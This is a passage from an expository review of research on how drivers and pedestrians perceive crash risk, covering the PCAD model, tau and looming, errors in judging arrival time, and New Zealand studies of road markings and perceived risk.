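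Kondoh's results suggest a way to reconcile the two. If perceived risk is proportional to the inverse of headway, it rises six times as much between two seconds and half a second as between four seconds and two. On a coarse scale, that smooth curve would look flat down to about two seconds and then steep. The drivers may also have learned to treat two seconds as the limit, since it is the standard advice in the Netherlands, where Lewis-Evans and colleagues worked. Telling these explanations apart would require a scale fine enough to detect small changes at long headways.

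### How hard it would be to escape

In Lewis-Evans's speed experiment, feelings of risk correlated at 0.81 to 0.91 with ratings of difficulty and effort, but only at 0.44 to 0.77 with comfort and the number of crashes participants expected. Participants answered all these questions on the same sheet, which tends to raise the correlations between answers. Even so, someone who says a situation feels risky may largely mean that it would be hard to handle.

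*A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2024) introduces potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD), a model that estimates perceived risk from how far a vehicle's current velocity is from a safe one. Velocity includes direction, so drivers can reach a safe velocity by steering as well as by braking.

The calculation starts from the rule, familiar to pilots, that an aircraft is on a collision course if it gets nearer while its bearing stays the same. Cars are too wide to treat as points, so He and colleagues check the bearings between the two front corners of the driver's car and the two rear corners of the vehicle ahead. If some of these bearings are turning left and others right while the distance shrinks, the vehicles will collide unless one of them changes speed or direction.

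The safe velocity region is the set of all velocities that avoid such an overlap. The velocity gap is the smallest change that would bring the car's present velocity into that region. If the velocity is already in the region, the gap is zero.

Suppose that Car B and its leader are both 1.8 m wide and exactly in line. Car B could become safe by losing all 10 m/s of its closing speed. It could also move 1.8 m sideways during the six seconds before it reaches the leader, which requires a sideways speed of only 0.3 m/s. The velocity gap is the smaller of the two, 0.3 m/s. More generally, for one car directly behind another of the same width:

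Velocity gap ≈ car width ÷ TTC

This approximation holds when the distance is much greater than the width, so in ordinary car following the velocity gap behaves like the second term in Kondoh's formula and adds little to TTC. It is more informative when the vehicles are not in line or differ in size. Behind a lorry 2.5 m wide, for example, Car B would have to move 2.15 m to clear it, and the velocity gap would be 0.36 m/s.

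The example also shows two simplifications in PCAD. It counts a metre per second of steering as equal to a metre per second of braking, although He and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may weigh them differently. It also considers only one other road user at a time, so if a lorry were alongside Car B, the model's easiest escape would be to steer into the lorry. He and colleagues suggest computing a joint safe region for all surrounding vehicles, but they have not tested this.

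### What the other vehicle might do

The velocity gap alone still gives Car A a score of zero. He and colleagues therefore replace each vehicle's actual velocity with a perceived one:

Perceived velocity = actual velocity + acceleration × anticipation time + uncertain velocity

The acceleration term covers braking that the driver can already see. If the vehicle ahead is slowing down, the driver reacts to the lower speed they expect it to have in a moment. The uncertain velocity covers velocity changes that have not happened yet, such as those caused by sudden braking or swerving by the other driver, or by imprecise control of one's own car. He and colleagues assume these changes follow a normal distribution, and they count only movement along the line that brings the two vehicles together.

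Let u be the extra closing speed from both vehicles' uncertain velocities. With cars 1.8 m wide, the velocity gaps become:

Car A: 1.8 × u ÷ 15

Car B: 1.8 × (10 + u) ÷ 60

The two cars' velocity gaps are equal when u is 3.3 m/s, and Car A's is larger when u is higher. When He and colleagues fitted PCAD to ratings of merging traffic, they got standard deviations along the road of 4.28 m/s for the other vehicle and 0.80 m/s for the driver's own. The average size of a normally distributed change is about 0.8 standard deviations, which would make u roughly 4 m/s. The velocity gap is then 0.49 m/s for Car A and 0.42 m/s for Car B, so a modest allowance for unexpected motion reverses the TTC ranking.

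Kondoh's formula has the same structure, as a little rearranging shows:

Risk feeling = 5 × (closing speed + own speed ÷ 5) ÷ gap

At 30 m/s, Kondoh's formula allows for the possibility that the leader suddenly slows by 6 m/s. Closeness and uncertainty are therefore hard to separate in car following, because a short headway feels dangerous largely for leaving little room if something unexpected happens. This allowance grows in proportion to speed in Kondoh's formula but has a fixed spread in PCAD.

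The acceleration term mattered very little in the model fitted by He and colleagues, although they list acceleration among the influences on perceived risk. The best-fitting anticipation time for the other vehicle was 0.01 seconds, so a lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s² would seem only 0.08 m/s slower than it was. In the model, the lead vehicle's braking affects perceived risk almost entirely by increasing the closing speed and shortening the distance.

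PCAD's last step is to multiply the velocity gap by a weight for the harm a crash would cause:

Weight = (other vehicle's mass ÷ combined mass) × (own speed ÷ reference speed)^α

The reference speed can be the speed limit, and α sets how strongly speed affects the weight. Speed has no effect when α is 0, and the weight is proportional to speed when α is 1.

### PCAD against rival models

He and colleagues tested PCAD on ratings from two simulator experiments. In the merging experiment, which He (2024) also reports in *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour*, 25 participants supervised an automated car on a two-lane motorway while other vehicles merged in front of it and braked hard. The 18 types of event differed in merging distance and braking, and the analysis used 414 ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

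In Kolekar and colleagues' obstacle experiment, participants drove at 25 m/s until a stationary obstacle suddenly appeared at one of 77 positions ahead, some well to the side. They steered to avoid it and answered with any number from zero upwards. The analysis used 2,496 of these events.

PCAD was compared with three other models. The first was a regression that used only the distance to the vehicle ahead and how hard that vehicle was braking. The second, the probabilistic driving risk field, multiplies the chance of a collision by its energy. Kolekar and colleagues developed the third, the driver's risk field, from the obstacle experiment. The table gives the share of variation in average ratings that each model explained (adjusted R²). For the last two columns, He and colleagues set each model's parameters on one experiment and predicted the ratings in the other.

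| Model | Merging | Obstacles | Merging, parameters from obstacles | Obstacles, parameters from merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAD | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Regression | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Probabilistic driving risk field | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Driver's risk field | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

PCAD's correlation with the ratings only tied with that of the best other model in both experiments, although He and colleagues describe it as superior. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 10, PCAD's typical error was 2.25 points for merging and 2.27 for obstacles, slightly larger than the 2.18 and 2.17 of the models designed for those experiments.

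PCAD's main advantage over the regression is that it transfers better to a new scenario. With parameters from the obstacle experiment, its typical error on merging rose only to 2.37 points. The regression still ranked the merging events well (0.88), but its predictions of their risk level were far off, with a typical error of 7.72 points.

The 0.90 is not comparable with the correlations from Malmö in the 1980s because He and colleagues first averaged the ratings for each type of event, which removes most of the disagreement between people. That disagreement remains in the individual ratings, where the error is more than two points on a ten-point scale. The figures are also based on one rating per event, so they don't measure how risk changes from second to second. Participants in the merging experiment had pressed a sensor to report risk continuously, but they pressed it in a fixed pattern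 whatever was happening, so He and colleagues did not use those data to validate the model's timing.

PCAD was not compared with TTC, so the results don't show directly how much it improves on TTC, but the obstacle experiment gives a strong hint. The regression responds only to obstacles directly in front of the car, and it responded to just 9 per cent of the events. In most of the other events, a car that kept straight on would have missed the obstacle, so its TTC would have been infinite. Yet the average ratings varied with the obstacle's position in a way that both PCAD and the driver's risk field could predict. People evidently also see danger in objects they are about to pass without hitting.

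The questions in that experiment gave PCAD some advantage. According to He and colleagues' account of how Kolekar and colleagues derived the driver's risk field, participants gave a number for the steering effort they needed. PCAD models how hard it is to avoid a collision, so it should predict such answers well, but it might do worse if people rated danger. The obstacles also appeared without warning, so the ratings may include surprise. A later survey of 105 simulated motorway events, reported in He's dissertation, again found that distance and uncertainty about other vehicles were important.

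### How bad the crash would be

Neither experiment was a good test of PCAD's weight for harm. Each had only one kind of vehicle or obstacle, so He and colleagues left mass out of the fit. They also set α to zero for the obstacle experiment, where speed was constant. In the merging experiment, the best value of α was 0.52, but any value from 0 to 2.5 gave an R² between 0.80 and 0.90. Kondoh's steady-following data suggest a higher value. With α at 0.52, doubling the speed at a fixed gap raises PCAD's prediction by about 43 per cent, but Kondoh's participants reported roughly twice the risk.

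Researchers who study traffic conflicts have a more direct measure of harm. Delta-V is the change in velocity that a crash imposes on a road user, and injuries tend to get worse as it increases. For a vehicle that runs into the back of another and stays in contact with it:

Delta-V = (other vehicle's mass ÷ combined mass) × closing speed at impact

Delta-V depends on the masses in the same way as PCAD's weight. Extended Delta-V applies this idea to crashes that did not happen, and Yastremska-Kravchenko and colleagues named it as a measure that combines closeness with consequences. An analyst takes the time left before the collision, assumes that the road users brake at a fixed rate during that time, and calculates Delta-V from the remaining speed. If braking would have removed all the speed, Extended Delta-V is zero. For paths that cross, the time left is T2, which Diwakar and colleagues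 also used.

A driver rolling at walking speed towards a parked car and a driver approaching a stationary car on a motorway can both be two seconds from impact. In this comparison, the cars weigh the same and the assumed braking is 4 m/s².

| | Walking speed | Motorway speed |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 1.5 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Gap | 3 m | 60 m |
| Time-to-collision | 2 s | 2 s |
| Kondoh's formula (a = 1, b = 5) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
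| Required deceleration | 0.4 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| Speed left after two seconds of braking | 0 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Extended Delta-V | 0 m/s | 11 m/s |

The two encounters have the same TTC and the same value on Kondoh's formula. But the driver at walking speed can stop by braking lightly, while the motorway driver has to brake harder than the 6.6 m/s² that the British Highway Code once assumed for an emergency. If the motorway driver braked at only 4 m/s², the crash would change each car's velocity by 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h.

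For cars 1.8 m wide, PCAD's velocity gap is also similar in the two encounters, at 0.77 m/s at walking speed and 0.90 m/s on the motorway. Any large difference in their PCAD scores must therefore come from the weight for harm, which depends on α. With α at 0.52 and the reference speed of 27.78 m/s that He and colleagues used for merging, the motorway encounter scores about five and a half times as high. With α at zero it scores only 1.2 times as high, and with α at 2.5 about 2,000 times as high. All three values fit the merging ratings reasonably well, so we can learn almost nothing from those ratings about how strongly harm affects perceived risk. A better test would keep TTC constant and vary the speed and the type of road user.

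Extended Delta-V also depends on the masses of the road users involved. If a 1,500 kg car struck a 75 kg pedestrian at 22 m/s and they stayed in contact, the pedestrian's velocity would change by about 21 m/s and the driver's by about 1 m/s. This difference could explain why the Malmö observers graded conflicts with pedestrians so severely.

But Extended Delta-V would not replace headway or the uncertainty terms as a predictor of ratings. It is zero for Car A, which is not on a collision course, and for Car B, which has ample time to lose its closing speed. It also depends heavily on the assumed braking. Raising that from 4 to 8 m/s² lowers the motorway driver's Extended Delta-V from 11 to 7 m/s, although a passenger would see the same scene.

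## How errors in judging speed and arrival time alter ratings

A computer calculates TTC from measured distances and speeds, but a person has to estimate it by eye. If a driver thinks a collision is six seconds away when it is four, a low risk rating may be a sensible response to a wrong estimate. Psychologists have studied such errors for decades, but they have mostly asked people when a vehicle would arrive and seldom how dangerous it was.

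### Time-to-collision in the image

As an object approaches, it fills more of the observer's view, an effect researchers call looming. Eclipse's *Tau Theory*, part of the documentation for a computer model of drivers, describes the psychologist D. N. Lee's 1976 theory of how observers could judge TTC from looming without knowing distance or speed. That would be useful on the road, where people judge distance poorly. According to Wann's *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, the benefit of having two eyes declines rapidly beyond about 10 m.

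For small angles, measured in radians:

Visual angle ≈ width ÷ distance

Rate of growth ≈ width × closing speed ÷ distance²

The angle divided by its rate of growth is called tau. The width cancels, leaving distance ÷ closing speed, which is TTC.

Car B is 60 m behind a car that is travelling 10 m/s slower. If the slower car is 1.8 m wide, it fills 1.8 ÷ 60 = 0.0300 radians of the driver's view, or about 1.7 degrees. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 59 m and the angle is 0.0305 radians. The angle is therefore growing by about 0.005 radians per second, and dividing 0.03 by 0.005 gives the correct TTC of 6 seconds.

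Tau has the same limitations as TTC. The image of the car ahead of Car A isn't growing, so even a driver who judged tau perfectly would need other information to feel that Car A was too close.

### Growth too slow to see

Doubling the gap cuts the image's rate of growth to a quarter, because the rate falls with the square of the distance. At 120 m, the image of Car B's leader would grow by only 0.00125 radians per second. Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer (2014), in *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction “Thresholds” of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity*, put drivers' threshold for judging closing speed at about 0.003 radians per second. Car B's driver could therefore see the gap closing at 60 m, but probably not at 120 m.

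The driver model that Eclipse documents converts such a threshold into the longest TTC a driver can perceive, and treats anything longer as infinite:

Longest perceivable TTC = √(width ÷ (closing speed × threshold))

Mortimer and colleagues note that studies of real crashes suggest a threshold about ten times higher, though they recommend the lower one. The two figures may describe different levels of attention, because people in experiments are usually watching for the change, while crash studies examine drivers who failed to avoid a collision. The table gives the longest perceivable TTC for each threshold, with the distance in brackets.

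| Vehicle ahead | Closing speed | Threshold 0.003 | Threshold 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 10 m/s | 7.7 s (77 m) | 2.4 s (24 m) |
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 30 m/s | 4.5 s (134 m) | 1.4 s (42 m) |
| Motorcycle, 0.8 m wide | 10 m/s | 5.2 s (52 m) | 1.6 s (16 m) |
| Motorcycle, 0.8 m wide | 30 m/s | 3.0 s (89 m) | 0.9 s (28 m) |

A driver approaching a stationary car at 30 m/s must brake at 3.4 m/s² to stop in 134 m, but at 10.6 m/s² to stop in 42 m, even if the driver reacts instantly.

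Two scenes with the same TTC can also look very different. A stationary car 180 m ahead of a driver travelling at 30 m/s is six seconds away, just like Car B's leader, but its image grows by only 0.0017 radians per second. Someone who relied on looming alone would see danger in Car B's situation but not in this one, even though it requires three times the braking. Drivers know their own speed and can often tell that a car has stopped, so they probably don't rely on looming alone.

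A motorcycle's approach is especially hard to detect because motorcycles are narrow. With the lower threshold, a pedestrian who needs five seconds to cross could detect a car's approach in time at speeds up to 86 km/h, but a motorcycle's approach only at speeds up to 38 km/h. Gould's (2013) *Perceptual Errors in Judging the Approach of Motor Vehicles* cites research showing that people are less accurate at judging when smaller vehicles will pass them.

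### Large vehicles and fast vehicles

Suppose a lorry 2.5 m wide is 60 m away and a motorcycle 0.8 m wide is 45 m away, both approaching at 10 m/s. The motorcycle will arrive first, after 4.5 seconds, and the lorry after 6. But the lorry's image is more than twice as wide and is growing almost twice as fast, so an observer who relied on image size or growth rate alone, rather than the ratio between them, would expect the lorry first.

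*Two's a Crowd* (2025), on estimates of TTC when several vehicles approach, notes that people in earlier studies mistakenly judged large, distant objects to arrive before small, near ones. This size-arrival effect suggests that people rely partly on simpler cues than tau. *Image Velocity, Not Tau, Explains Arrival-Time Judgments From Global Optical Flow* (Kerzel, Hecht and Kim, 1999) reached the same conclusion about objects that will pass the observer.

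In *Time to Arrival Estimates, (Pedestrian) Gap Acceptance and the Size Arrival Effect*, Petzoldt, Hoang-Sen Ngoc and Bogda tested the effect with 27 students who watched a virtual truck, bus, van, motorcycle or one of two cars approach at 30 or 50 km/h. The screen went blank 1.6 to 7.2 seconds before the vehicle would have arrived. In one task the students pressed a key when they thought the vehicle had arrived, and in the other they said whether they would have crossed in front of it.

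Students generally estimated that larger vehicles would arrive sooner. The average correlation between a student's estimates and the pattern that vehicle size predicts was 0.61 at 30 km/h and 0.40 at 50 km/h. The corresponding correlations for the gaps they would accept were 0.44 and 0.34. These figures may be slightly low, because the analysis left out six students who refused every gap in front of the truck or the bus in at least one condition.

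In Petzoldt's *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates* (2014), 48 students accepted gaps averaging 3.57 seconds in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h, but only 2.98 seconds at 50 km/h. They also judged that the faster car would arrive later than a slower car with the same arrival time. When Petzoldt replaced the real arrival times with each student's own estimates, the accepted gaps were almost equal, at 3.80 and 3.70 seconds.

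Petzoldt plausibly infers that people try to leave the same time gap regardless of speed but misjudge it. However, the estimates varied so much between students that the evidence is weaker than it appears from the two averages. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining difference, calculated from the reported test, extends to about 0.6 seconds, as large as the original difference. In a second experiment, which used real video and included both younger and older people, accounting for the estimates substantially reduced the effect of speed but did not remove it.

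If ratings followed these estimates, a pedestrian would rate a fast car as less dangerous than a slow one with the same TTC. But Lewis-Evans found that drivers rating their own speed rate higher speeds as more dangerous, at least above a certain speed. The effect of speed on ratings may therefore depend on whether the rater is in the moving vehicle or watching it approach.

### Vehicles in the next lane

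Road users usually see more than one vehicle, and irrelevant vehicles can affect how they judge the others. At Texas Tech University, 16 students in a driving simulator followed a car and pressed a button when it slowed down. Its brake lights were off, so they had to rely on its motion. They missed 4.7 per cent of the decelerations when no vehicles were alongside the lead car, but 13.7 per cent when two vehicles alongside it kept a steady speed. Nearly all the misses occurred when the lead car slowed gently, at 1.2 m/s².

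Another 16 students saw the lead car slow down for three seconds before the screen went blank, then pressed a button when they thought they would have hit it. They pressed after 62 per cent of the true time on average when there were no other vehicles, and after 56 per cent when vehicles alongside had braked first. The difference was 0.15 seconds for gentle braking and 0.11 seconds for harder braking, which is small compared with the error they made even without other vehicles. A missed deceleration seems more likely to affect a risk rating, because the rater may see no danger at all.

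The early answers also show why TTC needs a clear definition. When the screen went blank after gentle braking, the standard formula gave a TTC of 6.8 seconds. The true time was 4.1 seconds because the lead car was still slowing down, and the students' average answer was about 2.2 seconds. They may have responded when they would have wanted to brake, or added a safety margin. In Petzoldt's experiment, the estimates were fairly accurate on average, so no single correction converts TTC into perceived TTC.

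*Arrival-time judgments on multiple-lane streets* reports two simulator experiments in which drivers judged whether they could safely cross in front of cars approaching in two lanes. They accepted a gap more readily when a second car followed the first in the other lane, although only the first car mattered. One explanation is that people average the arrival times, so a later car makes the average longer and neighbouring cars that brake early make it shorter. Judging the two cars separately is also difficult. Baurès, DeLucia and colleagues (2017) studied how estimating one object's arrival time interferes with estimating another's.

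### Vehicles that speed up

An accelerating vehicle arrives sooner than its present speed implies. Wessels and Oberfeld (2024), in *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians’ visual time-to-collision estimation*, give the error made by someone who ignores the acceleration:

Overestimate = acceleration × (true arrival time)² ÷ (2 × present speed)

If a car travelling at 20.8 km/h and accelerating at 2 m/s² were five seconds away, someone who assumed constant speed would expect it 4.3 seconds too late. At 50.8 km/h, with the same acceleration and arrival time, the error would be 1.8 seconds.

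Wessels and Oberfeld had 26 people stand at a virtual kerb and judge when approaching cars would reach them. Their estimates for accelerating cars were about the same as for cars travelling at a constant speed from the same distance and speed, so they largely ignored the acceleration. The acceleration was large enough to see, since the slower car had more than doubled its speed and people can usually detect a change of 15 to 25 per cent.

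The standard TTC formula has the same error and also gives 9.3 seconds for the slower car. A rating based on this error would therefore agree well with TTC, but both would understate the danger. An analyst who treated agreement with TTC as proof of good judgement would miss the error.

A light around the windscreen that came on whenever the car accelerated largely removed the error. In *Auditory Information Improves Time‑to‑collision Estimation for Accelerating Vehicles*, Wessels, Zähme and Oberfeld (2022) found with 25 people that engine noise also helps. Practice with feedback did not help. In *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration*, people who learned after each trial how accurate they had been changed their estimates, but still failed to distinguish accelerating cars from those travelling at a constant speed.

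### From arrival times to danger

The evidence that these errors alter risk ratings is much weaker than the evidence that people make them. Petzoldt and colleagues came closest to testing this, because their students also rated how "dangerous" and "threatening" each type of vehicle was, from 1 to 6. The average correlation between these ratings and vehicle size was 0.30 for danger and 0.54 for threat. But the students rated each type only once, in a questionnaire at the end, so the ratings don't show whether a particular approach seemed more dangerous when they expected the vehicle to arrive sooner.

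Although the motorcycle was the smallest vehicle, only the truck seemed more dangerous or threatening. At 50 km/h, students wanted a longer gap in front of the motorcycle than in front of either car. Petzoldt and colleagues suggest that the motorcycle's typical speed or people's experience of riders might explain this. Among the other vehicles, larger ones seemed more threatening, so a truck could get a high rating because it seemed to arrive early, because it would do more harm, or both.

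Fear of a vehicle may also make people judge that it will arrive sooner. Li, Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *The role of arousal in the estimation of time‐to‐collision of threatening stimuli*, report that earlier studies found people expect threatening objects to reach them sooner than harmless ones. A correlation between fear and judged arrival time would therefore not show which came first.

Some ratings may hardly depend on arrival times. In *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger*, passengers' ratings of encounters with pedestrians depended mostly on how closely the car passed and who went first, both of which a passenger can see without estimating arrival times. Ratings were higher with a margin of 1.5 m than with 2.5 m, and higher when the pedestrian passed in front of the car.

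### Acting without an estimate

Drivers may also brake well without estimating TTC, in which case errors in stated arrival times would matter less on the road. Rock and Greville-Harris (2006), in *Tau(dot) as a potential control variable in visually guided braking*, describe a strategy proposed by Lee in which the driver controls how fast tau falls. At constant speed, tau falls by one second every second. If the driver brakes just hard enough to stop in time, it falls by half a second every second. This follows from the formula for required deceleration, which for a stationary obstacle gives:

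Tau = distance ÷ speed = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Each second of braking reduces speed by an amount equal to the deceleration, so tau falls by 0.5. A driver who sees tau falling faster than this should brake harder. *Visual Control of Braking* (Yilmaz and Warren, 1995) contrasts this strategy with one in which drivers work out the required deceleration from perceived distance and speed.

If drivers brake using Lee's strategy, the arrival times they state would be a poor guide to their braking skill. The strategy still requires that the driver can see the image of the object ahead growing, and it doesn't help a pedestrian judge whether a gap is long enough to cross.

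People's decisions to cross can differ from their judgements about whether a vehicle is stopping. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions*, had 30 people cross a virtual street in front of an automated car, then judge in a separate task whether it was stopping for them. When the car started six seconds away, people crossed early in 94 of 180 trials at 25 km/h and 125 of 180 at 55 km/h. But they were more likely to think that the slower car was stopping, and nearly 90 per cent initially thought so even when it kept a constant speed. Tian and colleagues conclude that when the gap is long, people decide by its size rather than by what they expect the car to do.

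Ratings could also be a direct response to looming, with no estimate in seconds. Kondoh found that the perceived strength of approach was roughly proportional to the inverse of TTC. At a constant closing speed, the image's growth rate rises with the square of the inverse of TTC, so a direct response to growth rate should have given an exponent near 2 instead of near 1. This favours tau as the cue people use, provided that the numbers they gave were proportional to what they perceived. If they compressed large differences, a response to growth rate alone could have produced the same result.

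## Lane markings, road edges and road layout

A driver alone on a road has no time-to-collision (TTC) but can still come off the road. A car travelling at 30 m/s and pointing one degree towards a verge 1 m away drifts sideways at about 0.5 m/s and reaches the verge in 1.9 seconds. Bends add to the danger because they use up the tyres' grip. Taking a bend with a 100 m radius at 25 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of 6.25 m/s². That is almost the 6.6 m/s² that the British Highway Code once assumed for emergency braking, so the car has little grip left if the driver makes a mistake.

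Ratings of an empty road can therefore vary for good reasons while TTC stays infinite.

### What raises ratings on an empty road

Charlton and colleagues measured how drivers rate the risk of the road itself. They filmed rural New Zealand highways when there was little traffic, and excluded from the analysis any point with an oncoming truck, a vehicle at the roadside or a pedestrian. The 69 drivers watched 36 clips of 45 seconds each and used the thumbwheel to rate risk as they watched. Their average ratings at 77 locations ranged from 1.93 to 6.68 on a scale from 1 to 10. Because there were few other vehicles to collide with, TTC can explain almost none of that range.

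The researchers compared the ratings with KiwiRAP road-design scores, not with a kinematic indicator. The KiwiRAP formula covers the road features most likely to influence three types of crash: running off the road, hitting an oncoming vehicle and colliding at an intersection. Across all 77 locations, the correlation between ratings and scores was only 0.08. Without the 20 intersections it was 0.77, so the two shared about 59 per cent of their variation at the other 57 locations.

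Both figures depend on how Charlton and colleagues chose the locations. They picked 35 for particular features, 22 because ratings there were high or changed sharply, and 20 because the road-design score was high. This sample has more extremes than an ordinary drive, which tends to raise a correlation. It also has many intersections, and the overall figure would probably have been well above 0.08 with fewer of them. A smaller Greek study that Charlton and colleagues describe supports the higher figure for open road. Kanellaidis and Dimitropoulos had 34 people drive through five curves on a divided road in Athens, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with scores from a German design guide.

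Charlton and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from the 13 features that go into the KiwiRAP score. Road curvature alone explained 53 per cent of the variation. Adding lane width, shoulder width, gradient and whether a barrier separated the opposing lanes brought the total to nearly 80 per cent. None of the other eight features improved the prediction. The researchers selected the five features using the same 77 locations, so the prediction would probably be somewhat worse on new roads. It also applies only to ratings averaged across people.

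Where ratings and scores disagreed, they did so in a consistent way.

| Rated riskier than the road-design score implies | Rated safer than the road-design score implies |
|---|---|
| Horizontal curves | Intersections |
| Narrow lanes | Power poles close to the road |
| Wire rope barriers | Ditches |
| | Narrow shoulders |

Drivers clearly under-rated 17 locations away from intersections, and 13 of these had a narrow shoulder (the strip between the traffic lane and the verge), a ditch or poles near the road. Shoulder width was also one of the five features that predicted ratings, so drivers evidently took some account of it, but less than the KiwiRAP formula does.

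Here, "over-rated" and "under-rated" mean only that drivers gave a feature more or less weight than it has in the formula. Testing which weight is right requires crash records.

### Why drivers overlook poles and junctions

Perhaps drivers don't look at poles and ditches. Charlton and colleagues recorded the eye movements of another 10 people who watched 20 of the clips. On one straight road with power poles close to the edge, each pole took about 2.5 seconds to move from the middle of the screen to the left-hand side, but the viewers' average gaze left it almost at once. None of them looked directly at a ditch beside another straight section. They often looked towards a sign warning of a bend, though, so they did not ignore everything at the roadside.

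This evidence is suggestive but limited. The researchers analysed only a few short segments. The sign stayed fairly close to the centre of the screen, where viewers tend to look anyway, while the poles moved out to the edge. People can also notice a pole without looking straight at it.

Fourteen people drove a 180 km route past 13 of the filmed locations and rated the risk aloud. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with those from the simulator. When they later watched recordings of their own drives and explained their ratings, they mostly mentioned curves, visibility, traffic and hills, and nobody mentioned a pole or a ditch. The simulator drivers still under-rated roadside hazards when they could study photographs for as long as they liked.

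Charlton and colleagues suggest that drivers think about what might cause a crash and give little thought to what would make it worse. A pole can make running off the road fatal when it would otherwise have been harmless, but it doesn't cause the car to run off. Their explanation can't hold for all risk judgements, because the conflict observers at Malmö rated encounters with pedestrians as more severe than encounters between cars. Perhaps people consider the consequences only once they have a particular collision in mind, and drivers who feel in control on a straight road don't imagine hitting a pole.

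Intersections need another explanation, because they do cause crashes and some drivers did mention them. Charlton and colleagues point out that an intersection makes no extra demands on a driver's control of the car, whereas a bend does. That fits Lewis-Evans's finding that feelings of risk are closely related to ratings of difficulty. The choice of footage may have mattered just as much, because viewers saw the intersections at quiet moments, while a road-design score covers all the traffic that uses them. A low rating is reasonable for passing an empty intersection, which may explain some of the apparent under-rating.

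### Centre lines in light and heavy traffic

Road markings are easier to change than bends. In *Risk, Speed, and Countermeasures on Rural New Zealand Roads*, Charlton and Starkey (2015) tested whether the markings in the middle of a road affect perceived risk and speed. The journal version is *Risk in our midst* (2016).

Charlton and Starkey had 75 drivers watch 25 one-minute films of real roads in a simulator. On the first viewing, the drivers used the pedals to speed up or slow down the film until it matched the speed they would choose in their own car. On the second, they rated the risk with a thumbwheel. The films showed four ways of dividing the road (a dashed white line, double yellow lines, a wide centre line and a wire rope barrier), each with both light and heavy oncoming traffic.

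| Division | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Dashed white line | Lowest risk ratings | Higher ratings, lower speed |
| Double yellow lines | Higher ratings than dashed white, similar speed | Highest ratings, largest fall in speed |
| Wide centre line | Higher ratings and lower speed than dashed white | Higher ratings, lower speed |
| Wire rope barrier | Higher ratings than dashed white, but the highest speed | Ratings unchanged, smallest fall in speed |

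The clearest result is that oncoming traffic made every road feel riskier except where there was a barrier, and there the average rating hardly moved, from 2.84 to 2.90. An oncoming car in the next lane is not normally on a collision course, so drivers who felt more at risk when only paint separated them from it must have been considering what would happen if somebody crossed the line.

The differences between markings are small. Starkey and Charlton (2015), in *Perceived risk, speed and countermeasures*, give average ratings of 3.60 for double yellow lines, 3.26 for wide centre lines, 2.97 for dashed white lines and 2.93 for barriers, based on the first 52 drivers and both traffic levels. The spread is less than 0.7 points, compared with nearly five points across the 77 locations in the earlier study. Each average also comes from only two or three locations. The researchers matched the roads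 by appearance as closely as they could, but with so few roads, an unnoticed difference between two of them could account for part of a gap this size. The change between light and heavy traffic is more trustworthy because the researchers filmed the same places in both conditions.

Drivers generally chose lower speeds where they felt more at risk. Average risk rating and average speed correlated at −0.63 across 40 points in the films, though the correlation was only −0.23 for individual drivers' answers. The exceptions show that speed is a poor substitute for a risk rating. Drivers went faster on roads with lanes more than 4 m wide than on ordinary roads, without feeling any safer. A 70 km/h speed limit slowed them about as much as a narrow road did, but only the narrow road raised their risk ratings.

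Ratings were also affected by things other than the danger of a crash. A police car at the roadside with its lights flashing cut speeds by about 15 km/h in the interim sample, while a large sign warning of a high crash rate cut them by about 2 km/h. The police car also raised risk ratings more than the sign did. Drivers may have assumed there had been an accident ahead, but some were probably rating the risk of a fine.

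To check the results on real roads, Charlton and Starkey had 23 people drive a 50 km loop and another 19 drive a film of it in the simulator. Speeds were again highest on roads with an ordinary dashed white line. Double yellow lines got higher ratings than dashed white lines, and a one-lane bridge got the highest.

### Where markings warn and where they reassure

Charlton and Starkey think double yellow lines raise risk ratings because drivers have learned to associate them with sharp bends and poor visibility. The lines give a driver no physical protection and don't narrow the road. If Charlton and Starkey are right, the effect depends on how sparingly engineers use the lines. They also ask whether painting the lines on more roads would weaken the effect.

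Road markings convey much less to drivers who haven't learned them. In *Using road markings in innovative ways*, Charlton describes an experiment with 102 drivers, most of whom drove on roads with new line patterns that indicated the speed limit. Everyone who had heard an explanation of the patterns could identify all three limits. Among those who had not, 60 per cent could do so with one design and 35 per cent with the other.

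Ordinary lines can instead make drivers go faster. Burdett and Nicholson (2010), in *Speed Management on Rural Roads*, measured speeds for a week at 14 sites near Hamilton, New Zealand, all on straight, flat roads with a 100 km/h limit. They paired roads of similar width and appearance but different markings. They excluded vehicles travelling in platoons, whose drivers could not choose their own speed, which left 58,366 speeds.

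Burdett and Nicholson report that vehicles travelled on average 13.7 km/h faster on roads with a centre line than on roads with no markings (confidence interval about 12 to 15.5 km/h). They travelled another 7.2 km/h faster on roads that also had edge lines (confidence interval about 6 to 8.4 km/h).

Those intervals are too narrow, because they treat every vehicle as separate evidence. Thousands of vehicles on one road can show precisely how fast people drive there, but not whether the paint is the reason. The results for the individual pairs vary a great deal:

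| Comparison | Difference in mean speed for each pair (km/h) | Average of pairs | 95% interval, counting each pair once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line against no markings | 6.4, 16.8, 13.4 | 12.2 | −1 to 25 |
| Centre and edge lines against centre line only | 16.3, −3.2, 9.1, 0.2 | 5.6 | −8 to 20 |

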